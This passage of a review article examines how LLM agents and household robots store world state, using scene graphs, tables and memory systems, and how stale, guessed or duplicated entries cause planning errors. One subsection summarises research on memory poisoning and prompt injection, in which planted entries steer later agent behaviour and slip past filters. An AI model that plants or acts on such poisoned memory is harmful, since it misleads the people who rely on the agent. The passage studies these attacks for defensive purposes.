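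The agent rereads the observation behind the first edge and finds no mistake. The observation behind the second mentions an east door, so the agent changes "north" to "east". This moves the study, bedroom and bathroom to their true positions on the map. The system then checks the whole map again, because a repair can create a new contradiction elsewhere. The agent can roll back a repair that made the map worse.

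A wrong correction can also remove a contradiction. If the agent put the bathroom east of the bedroom instead, the bathroom would move to (2, 3), where there is no other room. The map would then pass the check with two wrong directions instead of one.

### What map repair achieves

Zhang and colleagues first tested the search for suspect edges without a language model. Across 1,160 generated maps, it ruled out 47.8% of the edges on average. The remaining edges always included the faulty one for topological and directional conflicts, but only 42.4% of the time for naming conflicts. In six smaller tests of the ranking, the faulty edge came third five times and fifth once.

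GPT-4.1 then repaired random 60-room maps, 20 for each condition. The figures are the percentages of maps that ended without contradictions, though those maps could still be incorrect.

| Errors in the map | No tools | Edge ranking | Edit history | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 topological | 50 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 topological | 30 | 60 | 25 | 40 |
| 4 directional | 70 | 75 | 55 | 55 |
| 8 directional | 70 | 50 | 60 | 25 |

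Edge ranking helped with topological errors, where the cause may be far from the contradiction. Giving the model the edit history never improved on having no tools, and combining the history with edge ranking was always worse than ranking alone. Zhang and colleagues observed that the model spent its time undoing partial repairs it had just made when there were many directional errors. Other models responded differently. On maps with one to three directional conflicts, the full system raised GPT-5.5's rate from 25% to 75% but lowered the rates of two of the seven models.

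A more realistic test used maps that GPT-4.1 had built from walkthroughs of text adventures. Forty-two of these maps had a total of 534 contradictions. The table shows how many contradictions remained after repair and how many correct edges the repair lost.

| Repair method | GPT-5.5: remaining | GPT-5.5: lost | Claude Haiku 4.5: remaining | Claude Haiku 4.5: lost | Gemini 3.5 Flash: remaining | Gemini 3.5 Flash: lost |
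|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 609 | 33 | 874 | 32 | 841 | 32 |
| Edge ranking | 396 | 86 | 827 | 67 | 572 | 69 |
| Ranking and history | 458 | 89 | 625 | 31 | 837 | 51 |

In seven of the nine cases, the maps had more contradictions after repair than before. A simple program that deleted every edge involved in a contradiction left 98 contradictions and removed 56 correct edges, fewer of each than in either of GPT-5.5's tool-assisted results. Deleting the edge between the bedroom and the bathroom would leave the robot with no known route to the bathroom. But a gap in the map can prompt the robot to look again, which is better than following a false edge the wrong way.

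Even GPT-5.5's improvement may depend on a lucky choice of repair limit. Zhang and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds on five games from the same benchmark before choosing 20. GPT-5.5 with edge ranking reduced contradictions by 50.9% with the 20-round limit but increased them with the other three.

The rules also assume compass directions and equal distances. To make the adventure maps fit, Zhang and colleagues removed 160 of the maps' 1,673 connections, including non-spatial actions and passages that broke the rules. Rooms in a real house differ in size, so two could seem to overlap even if the robot recorded every direction correctly.

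The last test used two chapters of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, for which an expert had drawn a map of 35 places and 34 connections. LLM-MapRepair raised the share of places GPT-4.1 found from 85.7% to 94.3%, and the share of connections from 32.4% to 88.2%. But GPT-4.1's map also grew from 47 nodes to 143. If each place it found matches one node, 110 of the 143 nodes match nothing on the expert's map.

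## When the stored state is wrong

Any part of the stored state, including the map, can be free of contradictions and still be false. If a planner reads a false entry, it produces a plan that matches the entry, so checking the plan against the same graph doesn't reveal the error. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) separates errors of perception and memory from errors of reasoning, and notes that an error in one step can carry over into later steps and accumulate.

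A stored entry can be false because perception software misread a room, the house changed after a correct observation, the system stored a language model's guess as a fact, or someone planted the entry on purpose.

### A plan that passes every check

Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and the graph has mug M1 on table T1 in the lounge. A guest has carried M1 to the shelf H1 in the hallway, but the robot didn't see it happen. Someone now asks for M1 to go in the sink, and the model writes this plan:

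```
go_to(T1)
pick_up(M1)
go_to(S1)
put_in(M1, S1)
```

| Check | In the graph | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Do the objects exist? | M1, T1 and S1 have nodes | All three exist |
| Is there a route to T1? | Through the hallway | Through the hallway |
| Can the robot reach M1 from T1? | Yes, M1 is on T1 | No, M1 is on H1 |
| Does the plan reach the goal? | Yes, M1 ends up in S1 | No, M1 stays on H1 |

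The robot drives through the hallway, past mug M1, and fails at the table. The graph introduced a spatial error into the plan, but no hallucinated object. An agent with no stored location would have had to search, and might well have found the mug on the way.

This failure is at least easy to notice. If the guest had left another mug on the table, the robot might have mistaken it for M1 and picked it up, and a camera check would have confirmed a mug in the gripper without revealing the mistake.

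### What one wrong record does

The cleanest measurement of this kind of failure comes from *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents rather than robots. These agents change programs and settings on a computer and keep records from one task to the next. For example, an agent may have recorded that a branch (a separate line of work on a program) is unprotected. If the team has since protected it, the agent may try to overwrite work that it is no longer allowed to change.

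Of the 150 tasks in the main experiment, 125 required the agent to carry out an operation and 25 required it to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task with one record correct, corrupted or removed, while everything else stayed the same. The results are given as percentages.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Required operations completed | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
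| Corrupted record | 38.7 | 27.2 | 42.7 |
| Record removed | 45.3 | 35.2 | 9.3 |
| Corrupted record, with StateWise | 93.3 | 92.8 | 0.0 |

One false record led to unsafe actions in 64 of the 150 runs. Deleting it prevented most of these, but the agent still completed few operations because it needed the missing information. Deleting M1's location would similarly stop the robot from driving to the wrong table but leave it without a destination.

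StateWise first finds the records that matter. It changes or removes one record at a time and has the model plan again. A record r is decision-critical if this changes the proposed action:

P(T, I_r(S)) ≠ a

Here P is the planner, T is the task, S is the set of retrieved records, I_r(S) is the same set with record r changed or removed, and a is the original action. In the mug example, removing "M1 on T1" changes the plan, while removing "M2 inside C1" doesn't, so only the first record needs checking.

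The system then verifies the critical records. It reads facts about the computer directly and asks the developer about intentions, because no file can confirm them. It writes each correction to the store and keeps the old record as history. It then has the agent plan again and checks the new action before running it.

The agent did better with StateWise and a corrupted record (93.3%) than with a correct record and no StateWise (80.7%), so repairing the record can't explain the whole gain. The method's questions and checks probably help with other mistakes too. Repair is still essential, because without either the verification step or the written correction, the system completed none of the 125 operations.

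Simpler safeguards led to far fewer correct outcomes. When a person had to approve each action, the agent took no unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct. On a second set of 150 tasks with wrong records, Peng and colleagues prompted the agent to inspect the current state. It did so in 105 runs, and 42.0% of outcomes were correct, compared with 88.7% for StateWise.

The experiment used one controlled error per task and simulated replies from the developer. Verification also takes longer in a house, where a robot may have to cross two rooms to look at a table, than in software, where a coding agent can read a setting almost instantly.

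### A kettle in two memories

*EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied stale memory entries in simulated kitchens built from 101 videos of people cooking. The simulator keeps the true state in a hidden graph. The agent has its own belief graph, where each node has a source, a confidence value and the step when the agent last observed it.

In one example, the agent performs three tasks in a row. During the first, it sees a kettle in an upper cabinet and stores the location with a confidence of 0.82. When the third task requires the kettle, the agent goes straight to the cabinet without querying its vision model, then carries the kettle to the sink to fill it. Soon afterward, it tries to take the kettle out of the cabinet again but fails because the kettle is in the sink.

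The agent had moved the kettle itself, and its belief graph had the new location. But the plan relied on an old entry in a separate memory of what the agent had seen in each part of the kitchen. Storing the kettle's location in only one place would have avoided the error.

Recovery was easy because the simulator's error message included the kettle's true location. A real robot would only have found an empty cabinet.

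The results for memory are mixed. On one set of 47 tasks, an agent with a belief memory completed 42 and an agent without memory completed 32. A third agent had no persistent memory but completed 44, because the simulator kept giving it a description of the current state. An up-to-date description can apparently replace much of the memory, but one is rarely available in a real house.

In longer runs, the agent did several tasks in a row without a reset, and each version of the agent attempted 197 tasks. Memory reduced queries to the vision model from 8.0 per task to about 3.5, but more memory didn't always improve the plans. A version limited to 20 objects had the highest task success rate, while the version with no memory completed a slightly larger share of the key actions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to stale entries and to similar-looking ingredients that crowd an unlimited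 memory. In a separate statistical comparison, unlimited memory lowered task success by 4.3 percentage points relative to no memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Their agent also has a rule for old entries. If it hasn't observed a needed object for more than a set number of steps, it goes to look before continuing. The experiments don't isolate the effect of this rule. An entry's age alone would be a poor warning in the kettle example, since the agent had handled the kettle only moments earlier.

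### Treating stored locations as hints

*LookPlanGraph* applies a stricter rule, marking every movable object in the stored graph as unseen when a task begins, however recent the entry. The language model uses the stored locations to decide where to look first. When the robot reaches a table or cabinet, a vision-language model lists what is there, and the system replaces the old entries with the new ones. If M1 is missing from T1, the language model can choose another place to search instead of repeating the failed action.

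The main test had 50 tasks in VirtualHome and 50 in OmniGibson. For half the tasks in each set, the researchers moved objects so that the starting graph was wrong. The comparison includes SayPlan Lite, a simplified SayPlan that plans from the fixed graph, and ReAct, which explores but relies on a transcript. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | VirtualHome, Llama 3.2 90B | VirtualHome, GPT-4o | OmniGibson, Llama 3.2 90B | OmniGibson, GPT-4o |
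|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayPlan Lite | 39 | 48 | 27 | 40 |
| ReAct | 30 | 22 | 33 | 41 |
| LookPlanGraph | 60 | 52 | 35 | 42 |
| LookPlanGraph with perfect perception | 92 | 86 | 74 | 71 |

Half the tasks here start from a wrong graph, so a planner that never checks its surroundings can hardly score above 50%. Even so, LookPlanGraph had a clear lead in only one of the four columns. In OmniGibson, it was within two points of ReAct with both models.

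Looking again corrects stale entries, but each look can also store a new error. Replacing the vision model's output with the true contents of each place raised success by 29 to 39 points (last row).

The old locations were still useful. On 29 office tasks, success fell from 62% to 51% when the system had no stored object locations. Rechecking uses more tokens even when nothing has changed. On 177 BEHAVIOR tasks with correct graphs, LookPlanGraph and SayPlan Lite succeeded about equally often (60% and 61%), but LookPlanGraph used 1,472 tokens per action, compared with 524 for SayPlan Lite, not counting tokens for reading images.

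In a real office with 130 objects, the system completed 12 of 15 tasks. A person carried out the actions and supplied the camera images, so the trial tested planning and perception but did not include physical errors a robot might make, such as dropping a cup or missing a grasp.

### Phantom and duplicate objects

The vision models in LookPlanGraph often got part of a view wrong. GPT-4o matched every object and relation in 44% of the VirtualHome views and 59% of the OmniGibson views. Llama 3.2 90B did so in 26% and 33%. Repeated objects were a particular problem, and in one case one model recorded three apples when there were eight.

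Counting an object twice can do as much harm. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) describes a robot system that aims for one node per object, but acknowledges that the system can't guarantee this. Suppose the example graph records one mug twice, as M2 and M3, both inside cabinet C1. As long as the mug stays there, a robot sent for either node finds it. Once the robot has moved the mug to the sink as M2, M3 is a phantom node. An instruction to put all the mugs in the sink then sends the robot back to an empty cabinet. The existence check doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees real objects only if every node in the store is real.

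Moved objects make duplicates and omissions more likely. *DGSG-Mind* (2026) describes a robot that correctly updated its scene graph in 43 of 50 trials in which people added, removed or moved objects. The seven failures were one removal, three movements and three additions. The system records a move as a removal followed by an addition with a new identity, so a single missed detection can make an object disappear from the graph. In one sequence, it correctly deleted a controller that someone had taken away but failed to add it again when it was returned. The system waits until more than half of an object's stored shape is visible before it checks whether the object has changed. This prevents some false deletions but keeps outdated entries in the graph longer.

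Language models can also add hallucinations to the stored state when they work from text rather than images. Cheng and colleagues gave a model written descriptions of kitchen actions and asked it to produce the objects, states and changes directly. In an audit of 50 cases, the hallucination rate was 48%, and the simulator could replay only 6% of the results. When the model checked its own work, the hallucination rate was 42% and the simulator could replay 12%. The model often left out intermediate states that later actions depend on, such as a container being open.

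*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spatial questions in simulated buildings, such as whether an object fits inside a container. Explicit 3D information helped with questions that depended on depth. But models did worse with an imperfect 3D reconstruction than with images alone, because the reconstruction distorted the relations between objects.

*Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) argues that a false relation matters mainly if it involves the robot, the target object or its destination. In its system, such an error can trigger an unnecessary stop and a new plan, while a missed relation delays the detection of a real fault. The system rebuilds its graph in about 150 milliseconds, so most errors don't last long. A household robot's graph, by contrast, may keep a false entry about another room for hours.

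### Repairs that make the plan work

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested planners on 300 instructions, using scene graphs that were written by a language model and contained logical errors, such as a cabinet not marked as openable. A language model that planned directly succeeded on 27.0% of the instructions, LLM+P on 41.7%, DELTA on 46.3% and SCOPE on 70.7%. When its planner fails, SCOPE works out which fact the action needed, adds it to the graph and tries again.

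The experiment didn't also test the planners on corrected versions of the same graphs, so it doesn't show how many failures the graph errors caused. SCOPE's repair is legitimate only because SCOPE generates training data from invented rooms, where adding "this cabinet can be opened" makes it true. In a real house, the same step would store an assumption that might be false. KGLAMP runs the same risk when it chooses among possible graph changes.

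### Guesses stored as facts

A language model's guess about where to look for an object is often better than a random choice. EPoG, the planner in *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning*, starts with a graph of rooms and furniture but no small objects. For each goal object missing from the graph, it prompts a language model for the likely room, then for the likely piece of furniture. It adds the object to the belief graph at that location, without a precise position, and plans as if the guess were right until the robot has looked there.

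In one simulated task, the model predicted that a cloth was on a nightstand, but the robot eventually found it in a cabinet. In a test with a real robot, the model predicted that a cup was on a coffee table, but it was on top of a cabinet. The robot completed both tasks with some extra travel.

EPoG succeeded in 42 of 46 simulated homes. A planner that explored first and then used a classical method succeeded in all 46, but EPoG travelled 36% less. EPoG's four failures came from combinations of obstacles, such as closed containers and objects in the way, not from wrong guesses. However, every home contained the objects the task required. If a goal included a kettle and the house had none, EPoG would still add a kettle to its belief graph and guess a place for it.

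Such a node needs a mark that separates it from an observed one. With fields like those in EGO2WORLD, the example graph could contain these entries:

| Entry | Source | Confidence | Last observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 on T1 | Camera | 0.95 | 9:10 |
| M2 inside C1 | Camera | 0.90 | 8:40 |
| Kettle inside C1 | Model's guess | 0.40 | Never |

Without the source and the last column, a query for "kettle" returns a node and a location, just as a query for M2 does. The model that reads the result has no way to identify it as another model's guess. That guess could then lead to others, for example that the tea must be in the same cabinet.

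GAVEL's guess at the most likely room was wrong for more than half of unseen objects. *Imaginative World Modeling with Scene Graphs for Embodied Agent Navigation* (2025) describes another robot that adds imagined nodes to guide its search, in one case up a flight of stairs to the right floor. It found its targets in 65.4% of trials. The most common causes of failure included false detections, where the camera software reported an object that wasn't there. A wrong guess and a false detection can reinforce each other if the robot accepts a poor match because it expects to find the object.

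### Entries that someone plants

An attacker who gets a false entry into the store can influence every later task that retrieves it. Researchers call this memory poisoning and have studied it mainly in language-model agents in general, not in household robots.

Some early success rates for memory poisoning attacks may be higher than would be seen in ordinary use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier study, run largely under idealised conditions, in which more than 95% of attempts placed an entry in memory and more than 70% changed the agent's behaviour on most datasets. Filters for harmful content and memory cleaning were ineffective in that study because the planted text looked plausible and harmless.

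*MemPoison* (July 2026) finds that poisoning works across the memory systems and language models it compares. Defences that screen entries as they are written do much worse against attacks that go beyond a single corrupted entry, such as those in which several entries cause harm only in combination. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) notes that few researchers have worked on defences specific to memory. It adds that one earlier attack depended on storing the same content hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would stop it.

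*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a model reads, give only partial protection. It also describes a tradeoff that designers can't easily avoid. An agent that stores and retrieves more information does better on long tasks but gives an attacker more opportunities.

A household robot with a memory like L3M+P's is vulnerable in this way because it records what people tell it without checking whether it is true. Unlike many software agents, it can use a camera to check some reports, such as a false one that M1 is in the hallway. To check a report that the owner wants cabinet C1 left closed, it would have to ask the owner. The tests of L3M+P, EGO2WORLD and LookPlanGraph included no deliberate attacker, so how well these checks would defend against one is an open question.

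### Choosing among the remedies

Time stamps are cheap, but a single age limit treats a mug like a sink. A better rule would take into account how often each kind of object moves. Suppose a mug has a 5% chance of being moved in any hour and doesn't return by itself. The chance that an entry is still true after t hours is then

confidence when seen × 0.95ᵗ

An entry with a confidence of 0.82 falls to about 0.49 after ten hours. EGO2WORLD's agent looks for an object outside its current area when the confidence is below 0.6, so under this rule it would look again after a little more than six hours. It would never need to look again for a sink. The agent in the kettle example made no such adjustment. Its confidence of 0.82 reflected how well the vision model had recognised the kettle, which has little to do with whether the kettle was still there.

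Confidence values are useful against phantom objects if they reflect how likely each object is to be real. *PUF* (2026), a method for building scene graphs with uncertainty estimates, gives false predictions noticeably higher uncertainty than correct ones in its printed examples. A robot could look again at the uncertain objects before using them. This doesn't help with objects the detector misses, which were a major source of error. Asking a language model how sure it is may not help either. Hong and colleagues found that models committed to answers early and with high confidence regardless of the quality of the evidence, while people looked for a view that might prove them wrong.

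Recording the source of each entry is the natural way to guard against guesses, but it does little against entries that have gone out of date. The camera did see M1 on T1, so checking the source of that entry would not reveal a problem. Peng and colleagues started each agent with a wrong record in 32 sequences of four coding tasks. A method that screens records by their origin got 1.0% of the later tasks right, no better than an agent with no protection. StateWise, which checks whether a record is still true and stores the correction, got 92.7% right.

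Contradiction tests compare a new entry with existing ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, built a memory called MOSAIC that retrieves the stored entries most similar to the new one and uses a language model to check for conflicts. They put 50 errors into medical guidelines on high blood pressure. MOSAIC detected 33 of them (66%), and the best of six other memory systems detected 14%. However, the systems used different language models, and the test didn't count false alarms.

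About 60% of the errors that MOSAIC missed conflicted with entries too far away in the graph for its search to find. The rest were wrong numbers that looked plausible. Checks on a robot's store would miss similar errors. For example, if the store lists a nonexistent kettle on an otherwise empty shelf, no other entry contradicts it.

Detecting a contradiction doesn't show which entry is wrong. If the graph has M1 on T1 and a guest reports it on H1, keeping the newest entry corrects a stale location but also lets an attacker plant a false one, while keeping the established entry blocks the attacker but leaves stale locations in place. Only another observation can establish which entry is right, and the robot can save effort by checking just the entries that would change its plan. In this case the check takes little extra effort because the robot passes the shelf on its way to the lounge.

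## Whether the store has to be a graph

Most of the systems described so far keep the world state in a graph. They also keep it outside the model, update it and let software check plans against it, none of which strictly requires a graph. An existence check, for example, uses only the set of names V, not the edges, so a check against a text file of the nine names in the example house would reject the dishwasher as reliably as one against a graph database. Checks on preconditions and routes do need relations, but a table can hold those too.

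### The example house in other stores

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent memories by how they store past events. Linear stores keep events in order, as a transcript does. Vector stores retrieve entries by similarity of meaning. Structured stores include relational tables, hierarchies, and networks of entities and relations, so a graph is one structured option among several.

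A relational database could hold the objects of the example house in one table and the connections between rooms in another:

| name | class | relation | holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | sink | in | kitchen |
| C1 | cabinet | in | kitchen |
| T1 | table | in | lounge |
| H1 | shelf | in | hallway |
| M1 | mug | on | T1 |
| M2 | mug | inside | C1 |

To find out where M2 is, a query in SQL, the usual language for such databases, can follow the last column from row to row:

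```
WITH RECURSIVE places(place) AS (
  SELECT holder FROM objects WHERE name = 'M2'
  UNION
  SELECT holder FROM objects
  JOIN places ON name = place
)
SELECT place FROM places;
```

The database returns C1 and the kitchen. Cypher needs only an asterisk for this, so the graph query is shorter, but its answer is no more exact. The table is also easier to keep consistent. If each name can appear only once in the table, a new location for M1 overwrites the old one. In a graph, M1 ends up recorded in two places if the old location isn't deleted.

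A language model can also keep the state itself. *Statler* (2023) describes a robot system that does this with two prompts and no graph database. The world-state reader answers a request from the current state, and the world-state writer then updates that state. The system clearly outperformed others of the time on tasks that required reasoning about past steps. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025), a thesis that restates the method, argues that even an imperfect explicit estimate of the state improves decisions. But each update depends on the model, and the ledger test by Guo and Guo showed that a model can drop entries when it rewrites its own notes.

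| Store | What it can answer exactly | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Nothing, since the model works out each answer from the events | One more line, but the model rereads the whole history at every step |
| JSON state kept by the model | Lookups and counts if ordinary code reads it, nothing if the model does | A model call, which may also lose or alter other entries |
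| Vector store | Nothing, since it ranks entries by similarity and may return the sink for "dishwasher" | One new entry, while the old location stays until something removes it |
| Relational table | Names, properties, counts and distances, plus containment and routes with longer queries | Software must turn each event into a row with fixed columns |
| Graph database | The same questions, with shorter queries for containment and routes | Software must match objects to nodes, add new edges and delete old ones |

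If a table and a graph hold the same facts and offer the same lookup functions, the model receives identical answers from both. A graph can reduce errors more than a table only if it leads designers to record more useful facts, or if the model writes graph queries more reliably. Lookup speed may also matter in a large building, but slowness doesn't make an answer wrong.

### Graphs compared with flat notes

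The most careful comparison of the two forms is about conversations. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, broke memory systems into stages and varied one stage at a time. Their flat store keeps a summary, a list of facts and some keywords for each past conversation. Their graphs contain much the same information as linked nodes. In the larger version of LongMemEval, a test with very long chat histories, they measured how many of the relevant conversations were among the first five results:

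| Store | Relevant conversations found (%) |
|---|---|
| Flat notes | 70.6 |
| Graph that links similar notes | 60.4 |
| Graph of subject-predicate-object triples | 66.1 |
| Graph of entities with written descriptions | 76.6 |

Two of the three graphs did worse than flat notes, including the one made of triples, the form that L3M+P and AriGraph use. The best graph gained little from its edges. In a test on the smaller version, following edges to neighbouring nodes left the score for the first five results unchanged at 96.4% and raised the score for the first ten only from 99.0% to 99.3%. The written descriptions seem to explain the best graph's results, and a table could hold those too.

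The graph raised the score from 63.8% to 75.4% when GPT-4o received the original conversations that the search had found. When the model received only the stored entries, the graph lowered the score from 62.0% to 59.2%, because an entity's description contains less information than a summary of a whole conversation.

Hu and colleagues also ran HaluMem, which does count hallucinated answers. With GPT-4o, the graph version answered more questions correctly than flat notes (63.2% against 56.5%), but it also hallucinated more often (20.6% against 15.8%). The flat version more often left out information. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, and a robot that acts on each answer might be safer with the flat notes despite their lower accuracy.

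Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) had a more favourable result in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from the Agent+Graph workshop at VLDB 2026, a database conference. They stored Wikipedia articles in Neo4j as a graph of titles, sections, paragraphs and links. An agent then answered questions from MoNaCo, a set of 1,315 complicated questions, such as listing every battle of three Anglo-Dutch wars and its victor. They compared a model with no retrieval, one with vector search, and one with both vector search and graph tools. They report that the graph tools can halve the number of hallucinated answers with a modest increase in tokens.

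NICD's *Graph-Powered AI Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Answer Accuracy* states that Neo4j, which sells the database, funded the work, and that the study used one dataset and one model, GPT-5.4. Neo4j's *Independent study* describes the research as independent. The study tested question answering, not planning, so its hallucinations are false statements about history or geography. The graph version also had more tools than the vector version. These tools ran queries that people had written in advance, so the model avoided the Cypher mistakes described earlier. The gain may therefore come partly from good lookup functions.

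### Dated records in a simulated home

*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems in a setting closer to a robot's work. It simulated several days in a household, with conversations, robot actions, moved objects and changed device settings. The agent then answered 310 questions about what it had witnessed and wrote plans for 21 tasks.

Their own system, ObsMem, stores each change as a record with five fields: the entity, the attribute, the new value, the source and the time. If the robot saw M1 on the table and a guest later reported it on the shelf, the store would contain:

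```
(M1, location, T1, observed, 9:10)
(M1, location, H1, reported, 9:40)
```

The latest record gives the current state, and the earlier one remains as history. A fixed rule also labels each fact by how far the robot can trust it. A fact is "fresh" if the robot saw it and nothing has happened since that could have changed it. Here the mug's location is "stale" because it comes from a report. It would become "uncertain" after enough events that might have moved the mug, and "contradicted" if the robot found conflicting evidence. These records would fit in a table with five columns.

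All scores below run from 0 to 1. A language model graded the answers and plans, and the middle column gives the share of relevant events each system retrieved.

| System | Answers | Relevant events found | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.713 | 0.537 | 0.684 |
| A-mem | 0.575 | 0.355 | 0.542 |
| Mem0 | 0.554 | 0.378 | 0.526 |
| GraphMem | 0.457 | 0.243 | 0.481 |
| MemoryOS | 0.312 | 0.085 | 0.337 |

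GraphMem, which follows the graph design of Hu and colleagues, came fourth. The systems often found the right day but missed the relevant event. In one case, Bob usually set the coffee timer for 8:30 on weekends. He set it to 4:00 by mistake, and the robot corrected it to 7:00. When asked for the mistaken time, Mem0 retrieved the weekend routine and answered 8:30. ObsMem had all three settings with their timestamps and correctly answered 4:00.

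But ObsMem differs from its rivals in more than its record format. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 62 questions, switching off one part at a time. Removing access to the state records lowered the score from 0.699 to 0.597, and removing the step in which a model selects the evidence for the answer lowered it to 0.435. The selection step therefore mattered more than the records, and another store could have used the same step. The planning result comes from 21 tasks, and the comparison has no full-context baseline.

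### Memory systems that lose to the full history

A missing full-context baseline matters because giving the model the full history can work as well as using a memory system, or better. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, observe that memory systems often fail to outperform the full history in long tasks and sometimes do worse. One benchmark they cite for this is *MemoryArena* (2026), in which later parts of a task depend on earlier ones, such as buying a set of products that go together or planning a trip for several people whose wishes conflict. *MemoryArena* reports low success rates for the best memory methods of the time.

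Chen and colleagues then ran the benchmark themselves with Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives success rates in percent for the full history, three of the six other systems they tested, and their own system, MAGE.

| Method | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| HippoRAG2 (knowledge graph) | 20.7 | 9.6 | 36.2 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
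| Mem0 (graph of extracted facts) | 19.3 | 2.6 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| MemoRAG (retrieval guided by a small model) | 20.7 | 4.8 | 42.1 | 45.0 | 65.0 |
| MAGE | 39.3 | 15.2 | 56.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 |

All six of the other systems did worse than the full history in shopping and web search. In one shopping task, HippoRAG2 retrieved the second product but missed the fourth, which was gold, so the agent bought a unicorn design that didn't match. HippoRAG2 did better than the full history in travel, where facts such as a restaurant's city and cuisine suit a graph, but it still completed only about 26 of 270 trips. The leads in mathematics were one or two tasks out of 40.

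The memory systems didn't always save tokens either. In shopping, HippoRAG2 and Mem0 used 13% to 15% more tokens than providing the full history, because extracting facts and rewriting queries takes extra model calls.

MAGE stores the steps of a task as nodes in a tree and replaces the steps of each subgoal with a summary once that subgoal is complete. A model checks the summary against the steps it covers. If the check finds an error, the agent returns to the start of that subgoal and continues on a new branch, so the failed steps no longer appear in its current state. Across all tasks, MAGE's success rate was 7.8 points higher than that of an agent using the full history, and it used 55% fewer tokens. Without the check on new summaries, success fell from 39.3% to 32.7% in shopping and from 15.2% to 10.0% in travel, which supports verifying information before storing it.

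These results weaken the assumption that a network of entities and relations helps with any long task, though not the case for graphs in general, since a tree is also a graph. In shopping, the agent needed a record of what it had already decided, similar to GiG's outer graph, which records where the agent has been. None of the tasks involves rooms or physical objects, so we can infer little about spatial errors from MAGE's lead.

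Results on this benchmark also depend on the model. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several kinds of store on the travel tasks with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and all scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on a measure that gives partial credit. With a model this weak, the test can't show which store is better. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) rightly does not compare its results with published ones from a different model and test procedure.

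### Stored lessons that repeat a mistake

The content of a store can matter more than its format. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compare agents that keep records of past attempts with agents that also keep rules and summaries inferred from those records. They describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which a wrong rule influences what the agent does, the record of that attempt goes into memory, and the agent later infers the same wrong rule from the record.

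Suppose a household robot concludes that clean mugs are always in C1. It looks there first every time, so its records soon consist largely of visits to C1. If someone deletes the rule, the robot may infer it again from those records. A false entry deleted from a graph may return in the same way if other entries were derived from that entry.

The table shows success rates in percent with Llama-4-Scout on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld).

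| What the agent keeps | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 29.3 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| Records of past attempts | 41.6 | 45.3 | 20.0 |
| Inferred rules and summaries | 42.7 | 37.3 | 18.9 |
| Both | 33.3 | 35.3 | 7.2 |
| Records, with guidance discarded after each task | 54.7 | 46.3 | 30.6 |

Keeping both kinds of memory did worse than keeping only records in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models. The method in the last row, Anti-Persistence, writes fresh guidance for each task and then discards it. It was the best of the four memory designs in eight of the nine combinations, but it also learns when to write guidance and what kind to write, so discarding the guidance may not explain the whole gain. Wang and colleagues found that new rules tended to resemble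 earlier ones, which is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove it.

For a world state, this favours storing what the robot observed and working out the rest when a task requires it. Luo and colleagues likewise report that errors spread through a memory that grows without limit.

### A large graph with the wrong knowledge

A scene graph records where things are, but a plan also depends on what has to happen first. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, tested this in the game Minecraft, where making a tool can require a long chain of other tools and materials. They used the same model, wiki pages and recipes to build two graphs. The first, made with the GraphRAG method, links entities through facts such as "sticks and planks, used to craft, wooden pickaxe". In the second, each node is a goal, such as "craft a wooden pickaxe", with its required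 tools and materials, and edges lead to the goals that must come first.

The entity graph had 12,388 nodes, and the goal graph had 703. These are the success rates in percent with Llama 3.2 Vision, along with those for a simpler graph made only from recipes:

| Items to make | No retrieval | Entity graph | Recipe graph | Goal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 57.4 | 37.8 | 46.7 | 80.0 |
| Iron | 19.8 | 19.4 | 54.4 | 74.0 |
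| Gold | 7.5 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 72.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.1 |

The agent did worse on stone and gold items with the entity graph than without a graph. Leung and colleagues explain that a search for a stone axe also returns other items made from stone, and the model often fails to pick out the relevant information.

They also scored plans for soundness, but only for versions of their own system. Soundness falls when a step makes no sense, such as "mine a wooden sword", or when its preconditions don't hold. When the prompt had no list of required materials, the models had to work out the requirements themselves and still invented steps. Soundness then averaged between 0.38 and 0.82 across three models, whether or not the prompt included the goals from the graph. With the list, it was between 0.87 and 1.0. Software computes that list by following the graph from goal to goal, so the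 graph was useful mainly as input to a program.

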